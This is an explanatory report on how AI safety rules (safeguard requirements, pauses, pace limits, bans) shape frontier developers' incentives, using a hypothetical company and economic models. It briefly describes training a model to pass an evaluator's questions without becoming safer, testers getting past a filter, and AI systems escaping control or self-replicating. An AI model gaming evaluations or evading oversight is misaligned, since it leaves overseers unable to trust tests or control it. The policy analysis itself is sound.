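# How safeguard requirements, pauses and bans change AI developers' incentives to fix safety problems

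## The kinds of rule being compared

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and the companies themselves have argued over what rules these developers should follow. Some proposed rules let a developer continue as long as it has certain protections in place. Others stop development temporarily or permanently, whatever protections the developer has built. Supporters of both want to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping a terrorist make a weapon or AI systems escaping their operators' control. Fixing a safety problem can allow a developer to continue under the first kind of rule but not under the second, so the choice of rule may affect how hard developers try to fix such problems.

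### How the debate began

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who now number 31,810, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, but no such pause happened.

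Later that year the companies began to publish an alternative. Anthropic issued the first responsible scaling policy, a company's own promises about which protections it will have ready at each level of AI capability, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described the common form of these promises in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He called them if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place or delay release or development.

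Proposals to slow AI development returned in the summer of 2026. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. Within a week or so, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with draft rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but in November he still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill that combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause and federal approval of advanced systems, as reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

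GPT-4 could answer questions and write code, but it could not work alone for long. As of December 2026, AI models do a real share of the research that produces their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, Anthropic's models now clearly beat human researchers at one task, speeding up the training of a model, when both have the same amount of time. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI might start doing all the research that produces its successors in 2027. Congress has several bills before it that name specific dangers and officials. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. Legislators therefore have to choose between actual drafts, which differ in ways that aren't clear from their titles.

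### Trigger, exit and judge

The rules differ in what brings them into force (the trigger), what has to happen before the restriction lifts (the exit condition), and who decides whether either has happened.

Disclosure rules are the lightest kind. They require a developer to tell the public or a regulator what it knows. A pure disclosure rule stops nothing, so it needs no exit condition. Much of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, consists of disclosure rules. The Office of Rep. Obernolte lists model cards (public documents on what a model can do and how its developer tested it), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Company size triggers these duties, which are heavier for larger developers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence'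 Safety Accord*, reported that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which means each company judges its own compliance.

A safeguard requirement allows development or release only if specified protections are in place. In Karnofsky's example for the Carnegie Endowment, the requirement applies once a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system,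 where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Below this threshold, the developer only has to test the model. Because developers can't test the dangerous ability directly, they test the model on easier tasks, such as answering biology questions, and may leave a buffer by acting when it comes near the threshold. To meet the requirement, the developer must show that the protections work. Karnofsky suggests having this judged by a red team, people who try to break the protections and approve them only if they fail.

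A conditional pause also requires the developer to stop development once a model reaches a stated level of danger, until the developer shows that it has dealt with the danger. OpenAI's early framework contained both kinds of rule. OpenAI could not sell a model that still scored "high" on risk after protections, and it could not continue work on a model that scored "critical".

Two drafts in Congress show how much depends on who judges the risk, although both concern orders against particular models and may not halt all of a developer's work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a cabinet secretary could restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) explains that the order depends on whether the risk has passed, and that the developer can ask for a fast hearing at which the secretary must justify it. Breaking the order could cost $10 million per violation per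 day. Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, sets a numerical threshold: an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). But under that bill the government would first have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the government or to the independent evaluators and would have to weigh the harm that an order does to the developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, concluded that this makes a dangerous model very hard to block.

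Under a rule requiring approval before release, a model is kept off the market by default until an authority allows it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to this. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require developers above a set amount of computing power to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme for testing before sale. Harmless models would have to go through the same process as dangerous ones.

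A pace limit slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it. In one version from the AI Futures Project, companies must spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for building better models. In another, only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research. These limits apply to every frontier developer from the start and have no set condition for ending, although a regulator could adjust the numbers. The judge mostly checks records. The group prefers another version, a ceiling on risk of perhaps 1% per month. It requires much more of the judge, because outside assessors would have to estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe.

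An unconditional pause applies regardless of what a developer's models can do or how well the developer has protected them. The standard example is the halt that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, which would apply based on how powerful a model is and end mainly after a set time. Under such a pause, the judge only has to detect violations. A permanent ban, like the one on superintelligence in the Sanders-Casar bill, has no provision for being lifted.

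### One developer under seven rules

Suppose a company, Tarn Labs, has finished a model, Tarn 5. It plans to release the model on 1 January and start training Tarn 6 the same day. Then its testers find that Tarn 5 can break into the control software of city waterworks without human help. A filter blocks such requests, but the testers get past it once in twenty attempts. The engineers need four months, until 1 May, to build a filter that the testers cannot beat.

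The table gives the dates under each rule, assuming a competent and honest judge. The approving agency takes three months to review each model. The pause lasts six months from 1 January, and both the pause and the ban cover training and release of anything as capable as Tarn 5. The last column shows what would have happened if the tests had found no hazard.

| Rule | Tarn 5 released | Tarn 6 training starts | Tarn 5 released if harmless |
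|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 1 January, with the flaw reported | 1 January | 1 January |
| Safeguard requirement for release | 1 May | 1 January | 1 January |
| Conditional pause | 1 May | 1 May | 1 January |
| Approval before release | 1 August | 1 January | 1 April |
| Pace limit (computing shares) | 1 January | 1 January, but slowly | 1 January |
| Unconditional pause | 1 July | 1 July | 1 July |
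| Permanent ban | Never | Never | Never |

A pace limit can slow development a lot. If Tarn Labs used to put half of its computing power into new models and may now put in only 5%, a training run that took four months takes forty. But the company can still release Tarn 5 on 1 January with its leaky filter, because the limit covers only shares of computing power. The unconditional pause doesn't require a fixed filter either. The company releases Tarn 5 on 1 July whether or not the engineers have finished their work. If the pause covered only training, as the one proposed in 2023 did, the company could release Tarn 5 on 1 January.

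### Why the categories blur

Many campaigners for a pause want it to have no fixed end date. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes a halt of indeterminate length on large general models, including any that took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations to train. The pause is unconditional in that it applies whether or not a particular model is dangerous, but it would end once there was a broad consensus that developers know how to build such systems safely. PauseAI would also let regulators approve certain training runs when their safety can be assured, which is a safeguard requirement inside a pause. The Future of Life Institute moved in the same direction with its 2025 statement, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely.

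These exits differ from the one Tarn Labs had under the conditional pause, which it could end by building a better filter. No company can produce a scientific consensus alone, and engineering does not settle whether the public agrees. To a single firm, a pause "until proven safe" may look much like a wait of unknown length, even though the rule has an exit.

A safeguard requirement can amount to a ban if its threshold is too hard to meet. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that nobody had solved the problem of getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably without refusing nearly everything, and that there was no guarantee of when it would be solved. Under his example commitment, a developer that cannot meet the standard should not release the model or even keep a copy. The AI Futures Project thinks that even its 1% monthly ceiling might be extremely difficult to achieve, and compares it with US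 aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Holding frontier AI to a standard close to the aviation figure would ban it in practice.

Pace limits can also resemble pauses or safeguard requirements. Raising the share of computing power required for outside customers from 70% to 100% would stop frontier training, which is a pause. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* includes a speed limit in a responsible scaling policy. The company works out how fast it can safely advance with its current processes and promises to go no faster. Better processes would presumably allow it to go faster, as under a safeguard requirement. The promise lapses if keeping it would leave the company behind a demonstrably less cautious rival.

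How strict a rule is can depend on who judges compliance, even when its stated standard stays the same. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would have outside evaluators assess developers for catastrophic risk, but Anthropic's would let evaluators certify themselves, without a licence. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects these evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". If they did, a safeguard requirement would amount to little more than disclosure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a related worry about pace limits, asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all and pointing out that the company calling for a slower race is currently in the lead.

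## What a developer gains from safety work under each rule

Only the safeguard requirement gave Tarn Labs a reason to fix its filter, because the company had to do so before releasing Tarn 5. The unconditional pause blocked the release whether or not the company fixed the filter. Whether the company pays for the fix depends on what it costs, how likely it is to satisfy the judge, and how much the company would earn by carrying on. A small model combines these factors, using illustrative figures rather than estimates for any real company.

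### A worked example

Let V be the profit that Tarn Labs expects if it may continue, before it pays for safety work. Let p be the chance that it gets permission. Spending more on safety may raise p. A company that cares only about profit will choose the more expensive of two safety programmes if

(p_high − p_low) × V > extra cost

where p_high is the chance of permission with the expensive programme and p_low is the chance with the cheap one.

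Suppose V is $5bn. A basic programme costs $0.2bn and has a 30% chance of passing the judge's test. An intensive programme costs $1bn and has an 80% chance. The company pays for the programme whether or not it passes, and earns nothing if it fails.

Under a safeguard requirement, the basic programme brings in an average of $1.5bn (30% of $5bn), which leaves $1.3bn after costs. The intensive programme brings in an average of $4bn and leaves $3.0bn. Spending an extra $0.8bn brings in an extra $2.5bn on average, so the company chooses the intensive programme. It would do so for any V above $1.6bn.

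An unconditional pause, which is a ban for a fixed time, removes this link. Tarn Labs can continue once the ban ends, however much or little it spends on safety, so neither the first $0.2bn nor the extra $0.8bn lets it continue any sooner.

The same is true if there is no rule at all. The company already has permission to continue, so safety work can't earn it. It keeps $5bn if it does no safety work, $4.8bn with the basic programme and $4.0bn with the intensive one. On this one incentive, a ban is no worse than having no rules, but it lacks the reward that a safeguard requirement creates. The model counts only profits, so it leaves out the fact that under a ban the company isn't releasing or training anything dangerous in the meantime.

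### Changing one number at a time

The table shows the company's expected profit after safety costs, first for the cases above and then for four variations. For the fixed-length ban, the figures cover only the ban itself, because later profits are the same whichever programme the company chose.

| Rule | Basic programme | Intensive programme |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $4.8bn | $4.0bn |
| Safeguard requirement | $1.3bn | $3.0bn |
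| Fixed-length ban | −$0.2bn | −$1.0bn |
| Requirement with a nearly impossible standard | −$0.15bn | −$0.85bn |
| Requirement with a very easy standard | $4.55bn | $3.95bn |
| Ban with an exit condition | $0.55bn | $1.0bn |
| Pace limit unrelated to safety | $3.8bn | $3.0bn |

Under the nearly impossible standard, the basic programme passes 1% of the time and the intensive one 3%. The intensive programme's two extra percentage points are worth only $0.1bn. Both programmes lose money, so the company does neither and gives up on continuing. The requirement then has the same effect on safety work as a ban. If V were more than $40bn, the company would still choose the intensive programme, so a standard that shuts out a small developer might still motivate a very large one.

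With the very easy standard, the company passes 95% of the time with the basic programme and 99% with the intensive one. It has good reason to do the basic work, assuming it would fail without any, but no reason to do more. If V is $5bn, the intensive programme is worth its extra cost only if it raises the chance of passing by more than 16 percentage points, and here it adds only 4. A standard can also go from too hard to too easy without anyone rewriting it, because as safety techniques improve, a test that nobody could pass may become one that nearly everybody passes cheaply.

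A ban with an exit condition works like a conditional pause, because the company can get it lifted by meeting the condition. Suppose the halt costs Tarn Labs half of V, perhaps because customers go to foreign rivals while it waits. The intensive programme still leaves the company with more than the basic one, $1.0bn against $0.55bn, but its advantage shrinks from $1.7bn to $0.45bn. If the halt reduced V to less than $1.6bn, the advantage would disappear.

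A developer would gain much less from safety work if lifting the restrictions required a scientific consensus, as some campaigners want. If $0.8bn of work by Tarn Labs raised the chance of such a consensus by five percentage points, the company would gain only about $0.1bn at the reduced V. Its rivals would also benefit from the consensus, without paying for the work.

In the table, V is assumed to fall to $4bn under the pace limit because development is slower, whether or not the company's models are safe. The intensive programme then leaves the company with $0.8bn less than the basic one, the same difference as with no rule. The AI Futures Project's quota for published safety research would still make companies do some of the safety work, but they would earn nothing extra if their research succeeded.

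*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also keeps pace and safety work separate. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance their AI, while safety improves at a constant speed that neither firm can change. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. If the danger is high enough, profit-seeking firms may slow down even if no government requires it, because a disaster would end their profits. Slowing down reduces the risk by giving safety time to catch up. But firms can't affect the speed of safety progress, so the model can't show whether a slower pace would lead them to do more safety work or less.

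The last variation is a programme that fools the judge. It costs $0.3bn and passes 75% of the time without making the model any less dangerous. Engineers might, for example, train the model to do well on the kinds of question the judge is known to ask. This leaves $3.45bn, compared with $3.0bn from the intensive programme, so the requirement would lead a company interested only in profit to choose the programme that only makes its model look safe.

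A judge can prevent this without catching every fake, because the fake programme becomes less profitable than the intensive one once its pass rate falls below 66%. A fine of more than $1.8bn would also make the intensive programme the better choice, if the judge recognised the fake in each of the 25% of cases where it failed.

Retries create a similar problem. The company gets one attempt in the example, but a real developer could probably try again. If passing is partly luck and waiting loses the company nothing, Tarn Labs does best by submitting basic work repeatedly. It would need a little over three attempts on average and would keep about $4.3bn, against $3.75bn if it repeated the intensive programme until it passed. The intensive programme becomes the better choice again if each failure reduces what the company can still gain by more than about 8%. A judge could ensure this by imposing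 a waiting period after each failure.

Whether a safeguard requirement rewards safety work therefore depends heavily on its standard. The company must be able to meet the standard, cheap safety work must usually fail it, and it must be hard to pass without reducing the danger. A halt can restore much of the same reward if it can be lifted under a standard that meets these conditions.

### What the example leaves out

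Besides permission to continue, safety work can help a company keep customers who might abandon an unsafe product. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models this as a repeated game in which users adjust how much they trust developers, and developers decide whether to bear the extra cost of a safe system. Developers who release unsafe systems also face a penalty. In the model, stronger penalties make safe development more attractive in the long run, while weak enforcement lets unsafe developers survive or even become dominant.

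Liability can have a similar effect. If the intensive programme cut the chance of an $8bn accident by more than ten percentage points, and Tarn Labs had to pay for the damage, the expected saving would cover the extra $0.8bn without any safeguard requirement. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Reputation and liability also matter mainly to companies with products in use. A ban on new releases weakens both, although the company would still have to look after products it had already sold.

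Governments can pay for safety research themselves, which matters most when companies have little reason to. With the very easy standard, a subsidy of just over $0.6bn would make Tarn Labs prefer the intensive programme. During a fixed-length ban, the government would have to cover the whole $1bn. That may be a reasonable price for a government that wants both a ban and more safety research, but it should count this cost when comparing a ban with a safeguard requirement.

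Companies can also spend money on lobbying to change the rule. If $0.2bn of lobbying raised the chance that Congress would lift a ban by ten percentage points, that would be worth $0.5bn to Tarn Labs. Safety work might help to persuade Congress, in which case the ban has an informal exit condition. The company also has a reason to lobby under a safeguard requirement, since an easier test would save it $0.8bn in safety costs.

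The example also ignores that a company may expect the ban to end. If a safeguard requirement will apply afterwards, the company can use the time to prepare for it. Engineers who can't train new models may also move to safety research because they have time for it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause, defines pausing as "temporarily halting to maximize safety". Because this definition assumes the extra safety work, the model isn't evidence that companies would do that work during a pause.

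### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Tarn Labs does all its own safety work, but many AI products pass through more than one company. A frontier developer might build a general-purpose model that a medical software firm adapts for hospitals. Either company could make the product safer, and each would prefer the other to pay. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

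In the paper's model, the regulator first announces the minimum. The generalist, which is the company that builds the general-purpose AI, then decides how much to invest in safety and performance. A specialist adapts the AI and can improve it further. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety and performance of the final product. If either walks away, both get nothing.

The simplest version of the model considers only safety, and its numbers have no units. Revenue equals the safety level of the final product, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each improvement costs more than the last. If there is no rule and the two companies split revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. Each then earns 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625 in costs, for a profit of 0.1875.

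Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.49, which is below the product's current level. Without the rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, so any cut by the generalist makes the final product less safe and less valuable. With the rule, the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.49 whatever the generalist does. The generalist can then invest nothing in safety, which raises its payoff to 0.245. The specialist barely breaks even, and the product's safety falls to 0.49.

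A lower minimum can reduce safety further. With equal shares, the generalist gains from this tactic whenever the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Letting the companies negotiate their shares doesn't help either. When Laufer and colleagues allowed this in their own example with a minimum of 0.49, the generalist received about 88% of the revenue and safety still fell to 0.49.

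Both companies can gain, however, if the regulator sets a high enough minimum for each. Suppose the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1.0. Each company adds 0.5, so safety doubles, and each company's payoff rises from 3/16 to 1/4. Without the rule, neither would do this much, because each pays the full cost of its extra work but gets only half the resulting revenue. Even if they agreed to do more, the specialist would gain by breaking the agreement once the generalist had invested. Both might reasonably ask for the rule because it stops either company from leaving the work to the other.

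Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak minimum for the specialist will backfire in a broad class of these games, those with quadratic costs in which both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule. This doesn't happen when the regulator covers only the generalist, or when the minimum is higher than the level the companies would reach anyway, although a very high minimum can make them abandon the product. The safeguard requirements proposed for frontier developers fall on the generalist, so this problem is mainly a reason not to replace those requirements with weak rules for the companies that use the developers' models.

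*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found that minimum safety requirements don't backfire in a model with one provider and several competing firms downstream. A requirement below the level the market already reaches changes nothing, and a higher one raises investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier model to that model's simpler costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining.

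The disagreement seems to stem from how downstream firms respond when the provider does less. In the model from Laufer and colleagues, the downstream specialist adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever it receives, until a rule forces it to fill the gap. Downstream firms in Tsoy's model aim for a fixed total, so they fill the gap even without a rule, and a weak rule gives the provider no new opportunity to save money. Both papers are purely theoretical, so neither shows which kind of firm is more common.

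Tsoy's model also covers some of the factors missing from the Tarn Labs example. Accidents cost customers money, so they pay the provider more for a safer AI model, but the provider may still invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Fines for accidents increase safety investment and reduce profits. Subsidies increase both but cost public money. Strict minimum standards may lead downstream firms to stop using the AI model or the provider to leave the market, which is also the danger of the nearly impossible standard above.

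These results apply best to harms that customers notice, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A hospital has little reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a weapon, so the market may produce very little of that kind of safety. Laufer and colleagues point out that if it produces none, a weak rule can't make things worse, because there is no voluntary investment to displace.

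### Punishing unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones

Besides costing money, safety work can let a developer's competitors overtake it. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which two developers compete for a large prize. In each round, a safe developer pays a small cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and moves faster, at speed 1.5 in the main example. Developers that finish together share the prize. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster, which wipes out everything it has gained. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy has been more profitable.

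The results depend on how likely disaster is for a developer that is unsafe throughout. If the chance is below 33%, developers as a group do better when all are unsafe, because the extra speed is worth more than the occasional loss. If it is above 78%, safe development is better for the group and also spreads without help. Between these values, developers would do better if all were safe, but unsafe development takes over.

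The upper boundary is high because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival. Two developers of the same kind split the prize equally, but unsafe developers get their share 1.5 times as fast. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind of rival, being unsafe is therefore 4.5 times as profitable as being safe, before accounting for any disaster. The chance of disaster must be above 78% to cancel that advantage.

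Han and colleagues then let safe developers influence their rivals. A punisher slows a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

Punishment reduced unsafe development in the middle range, even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. Rewards helped only if they sped up the recipient by more than they slowed the giver, and safe developers could free-ride by accepting rewards without giving any. Rewards could still do better than punishment when they were large and efficient. In one example, a reward added 3 to the recipient's speed and took 1.5 from the giver's. Rewarders then had an advantage over unsafe developers once the chance of disaster reached about 44%, instead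 of 78%.

In the low-risk range, efficient punishment did harm in the model because it suppressed fast development that was better for the group. Rewards did not have this effect. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when a technology's danger is still unknown, and strong penalties when it is clear early on that the danger is high.

This advice needs some care when the danger is a catastrophe, because the "group" in the model consists only of developers, and a disaster wipes out the unsafe developer's gains but harms nobody else. If the model counted deaths among the public, unsafe development would be worth the risk in far fewer cases, and too much punishment would be a smaller worry. The model's incentives also come from rivals, whereas a safeguard requirement comes from a government. Such a requirement still combines the two approaches, since it lets safe developers proceed and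 holds back unsafe ones.

In the race model, slowing every developer by the same proportion would make almost no difference to their choices, because those depend on how much faster unsafe developers are than safe ones. But if a limit held everyone to the same speed, cutting corners would no longer win the race. Such a limit could remove one of the main reasons to skip safety work, even if it didn't reward that work. With the paper's figures, developers would then do better to work safely whenever the chance of disaster was above about 2%.

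In a follow-up, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) looked for a way to penalise unsafe developers without knowing the level of danger in advance. In their model, pairs of developers could agree to be safe, and only those who agreed and then cheated were penalised. A developer that refused could take risks without penalty, but rivals who would have been safe under an agreement then took risks too. When the danger was low, most developers refused to agree and moved fast. When the danger was in the middle range, agreements reduced unsafe development by more than punishment alone, and they worked whether the penalty came from the other developer or from an outside institution. When penalties were weak relative to what the punisher gave up to impose them, some developers signed up and cheated.

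## The case for requiring safeguards

Several early advocates of conditional rules thought that stopping would be safer if the whole world did it. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with people's, at more than 10% if developers built advanced systems soon. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop scaling policies, wrote that an immediate pause would be the safest action in an ideal world. Both doubted that governments would agree to a pause that was global, lasting and well enforced, so they looked for a rule that could provide much of the same protection without that agreement. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and discloses a financial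 interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### One rule from start to finish

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) illustrates the rule on chemical and biological weapons described earlier with a hypothetical malicious person who has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. A model might reach the rule's threshold if its advice gave this person more than a 10% chance of success.

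The ideal test would recruit such people, give the model to only some of them, and count how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run it, because success would mean releasing a weapon. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to do the hardest laboratory steps with a pathogen that doesn't spread between people. They can also have a human expert advise volunteers by chat, then turn the transcripts into questions for the model, such as what went wrong in a photographed experiment. The easiest tests to run are written questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on those probably can't guide a novice through the real task, but a good score doesn't prove that it can, because the model may have memorised similar questions. Testers also have to try better prompts and extra tools, which may bring out abilities that a quick test misses.

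To keep users from getting the dangerous advice, the developer might train the model to refuse, have another AI monitor requests, or remove the knowledge from the model. The developer also needs to protect the model's weights, because anyone who stole them could undo the refusal training.

If the protections aren't ready in time, the developer has to wait. Karnofsky thinks that in practice it would have to pause development when tests showed a model getting close to the threshold. Google DeepMind made a similar promise in its 2024 framework to pause release or development, although the framework also allowed the company to respond with extra measures such as more precise tests.

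Suppose Tarn Labs expects to reach the threshold in 12 months, but its current team needs 15 months to build the protections. The rule will then delay the company by three months. If each month of delay costs it $100m in profit, it should be willing to pay up to $300m for extra engineers who could finish on time. If new tests show that the threshold is only nine months away, the delay grows to six months, and avoiding it is worth up to $600m.

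### A deadline for safety work

Christiano supported even the early company policies mainly because they created "urgency around key protective measures". The policies also made a pause more likely if companies couldn't put those measures in place quickly enough. A vague promise to improve safety later would have neither effect.

Karnofsky expected companies to plan backwards from the threshold, as Tarn Labs does in the example. He also hoped for a "race to the top": if companies can sell powerful models only with strong protections, they have to be good at protections to compete. He pointed to Anthropic's statement that its security and safety teams had needed to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next safety level. This is the company's own account, and it is evidence that spending on safety work increased, not that the work succeeded.

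The entrepreneur Ron Bodkin wants regulators to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. More dangerous models would require stronger evidence. Without real progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, a developer couldn't make the case, so it couldn't release the model or, eventually, even train it. Bodkin would start with the largest developers, perhaps in California, and later extend the requirement to other countries.

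Under Karnofsky's rule, a developer can carry on until a test suggests danger, whereas Bodkin's rule requires the developer to explain why its model is safe. This rewards scientific understanding as well as better filters, because a company that doesn't know why its model behaves well will struggle to write a convincing case. If nobody knows how to show that a very capable system will stay under control, the requirement acts as a ban, as Bodkin intends. It then motivates safety work only if companies think they could work out how in time to profit.

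### Stopping only when protections fall short

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2023 that a conditional pause was clearly better than a temporary unconditional one. In his version, a developer would have to stop improving a model's capabilities once standard tests showed that it was too risky, and could continue after showing that the danger would not arise. One possible trigger was a model that could, with 80% reliability, do 80% of the tasks needed to copy itself and keep running without human help.

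Shah thought that a later pause might last longer. Evidence of danger should become clearer as models improve, which would make governments more willing to stop development and keep it stopped. Safety researchers could then have more time in total. They would also learn from watching people use the models, and perhaps from studying stronger ones, although supporters of an immediate halt dispute how much safety research needs stronger models.

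Shah thought an unconditional pause would be easier to explain to the public than conditional rules, easier to write correctly and harder for companies to game. He wasn't very worried about gaming in the short term, because he expected the leading companies to care at least somewhat about safety. Legislators may not want to rely on companies' concern for safety as competition grows. Shah also thought a permanent, worldwide halt might be among the best outcomes if it were possible, so his preference for conditional rules applies only to the choices he considered realistic.

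Karnofsky worried that a campaign for a global pause would produce a partial one. A government might ban large training runs but let companies keep improving their existing models and stockpiling chips. Progress could be extremely fast once the ban ended. Researchers might move to countries without a ban, or the most cautious people might leave the field while others found loopholes.

He didn't reject every partial pause. He thought a US moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could put limits on the risk, even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries had not joined. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it and it did nothing about chips or algorithms. He cared more about whether a rule would last and had a sensible condition for ending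 than about whether it was called a pause.

Safeguard requirements have a similar problem if they cover only some developers. Karnofsky acknowledged that careful companies could follow the rule while reckless ones moved ahead. He suggested that voluntary commitments include an escape clause, which lets a company drop its promise if a rival that made no such promise is close to building a more capable model. A law can't easily include such a clause without becoming weaker. Still, a careful company loses less under a safeguard requirement than under a pause, because it has to wait only when its protections aren't ready.

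### Who would support a conditional rule

Conditional rules may also attract people who disagree about the danger. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky listed people who consider catastrophic AI risks far-fetched, people who expect companies to solve the problems in time, and people who care most about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. All of them would probably oppose an immediate pause but could accept that some future model might justify one. People who expect the danger soon would also expect the rule to bring protections soon, and people who think it will never arrive would expect the rule to require little more than tests.

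A letter to US Senate leaders in September 2026 provides some evidence of this broader support. In it, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models (ARI 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The signatories described these demands as a minimum, so some may want much more.

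Agreement among advocates hasn't been enough to move Congress. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that members of both parties were promoting AI safety bills that month, but House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the election. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. It is also unclear whether the public prefers conditional rules. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay cited surveys suggesting considerable support for a strictly enforced global pause.

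A conditional pause would also be easier to introduce, Shah argued, because nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing. This was a fair point in 2023, when the proposed thresholds lay above the abilities of existing models, but it is weaker now. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, in a letter that Solender quotes, wrote of "rogue AI agent swarms hacking into public websites and systems". A threshold for hacking without human help might therefore cover models that companies already sell, and the companies would have to fix or withdraw them. A government that waits for clearer evidence before setting a threshold may lose the advantage Shah described.

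### Could it cut the risk tenfold?

Christiano estimated that very good scaling policies, if companies implemented them effectively, might reduce the risk of catastrophe by a factor of ten. He thought clear signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe. For example, he put the chance that Anthropic's first threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. Realistic requirements would then lead developers either to control the danger or to stop.

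The 90% figure is a judgement, not a calculation, and it requires both the warning and the response to work nearly every time. If the warning comes early enough in 95% of the cases that would otherwise end in catastrophe, the response must succeed in about 95% of the cases with early enough warning to prevent 90% of catastrophes.

The estimate also assumes international regulation, not just voluntary company policies. When a commenter challenged it, Christiano replied that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". He didn't expect every company to adopt good policies voluntarily, and he thought the public should demand more safety than companies would choose. He supported company policies partly because he expected them to lead to regulation, by giving governments tested procedures to copy and by making serious precautions normal.

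The commenter thought the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment is. Developers may solve the problem without a pause if it is fairly easy, and a few extra years won't be enough if it is extremely hard, so a pause of that length makes the difference only if the difficulty lies in between. The commenter forecast that even a strong international treaty would reduce the risk only from about 60% to about 50%, whereas a tenfold reduction would bring it to 6%.

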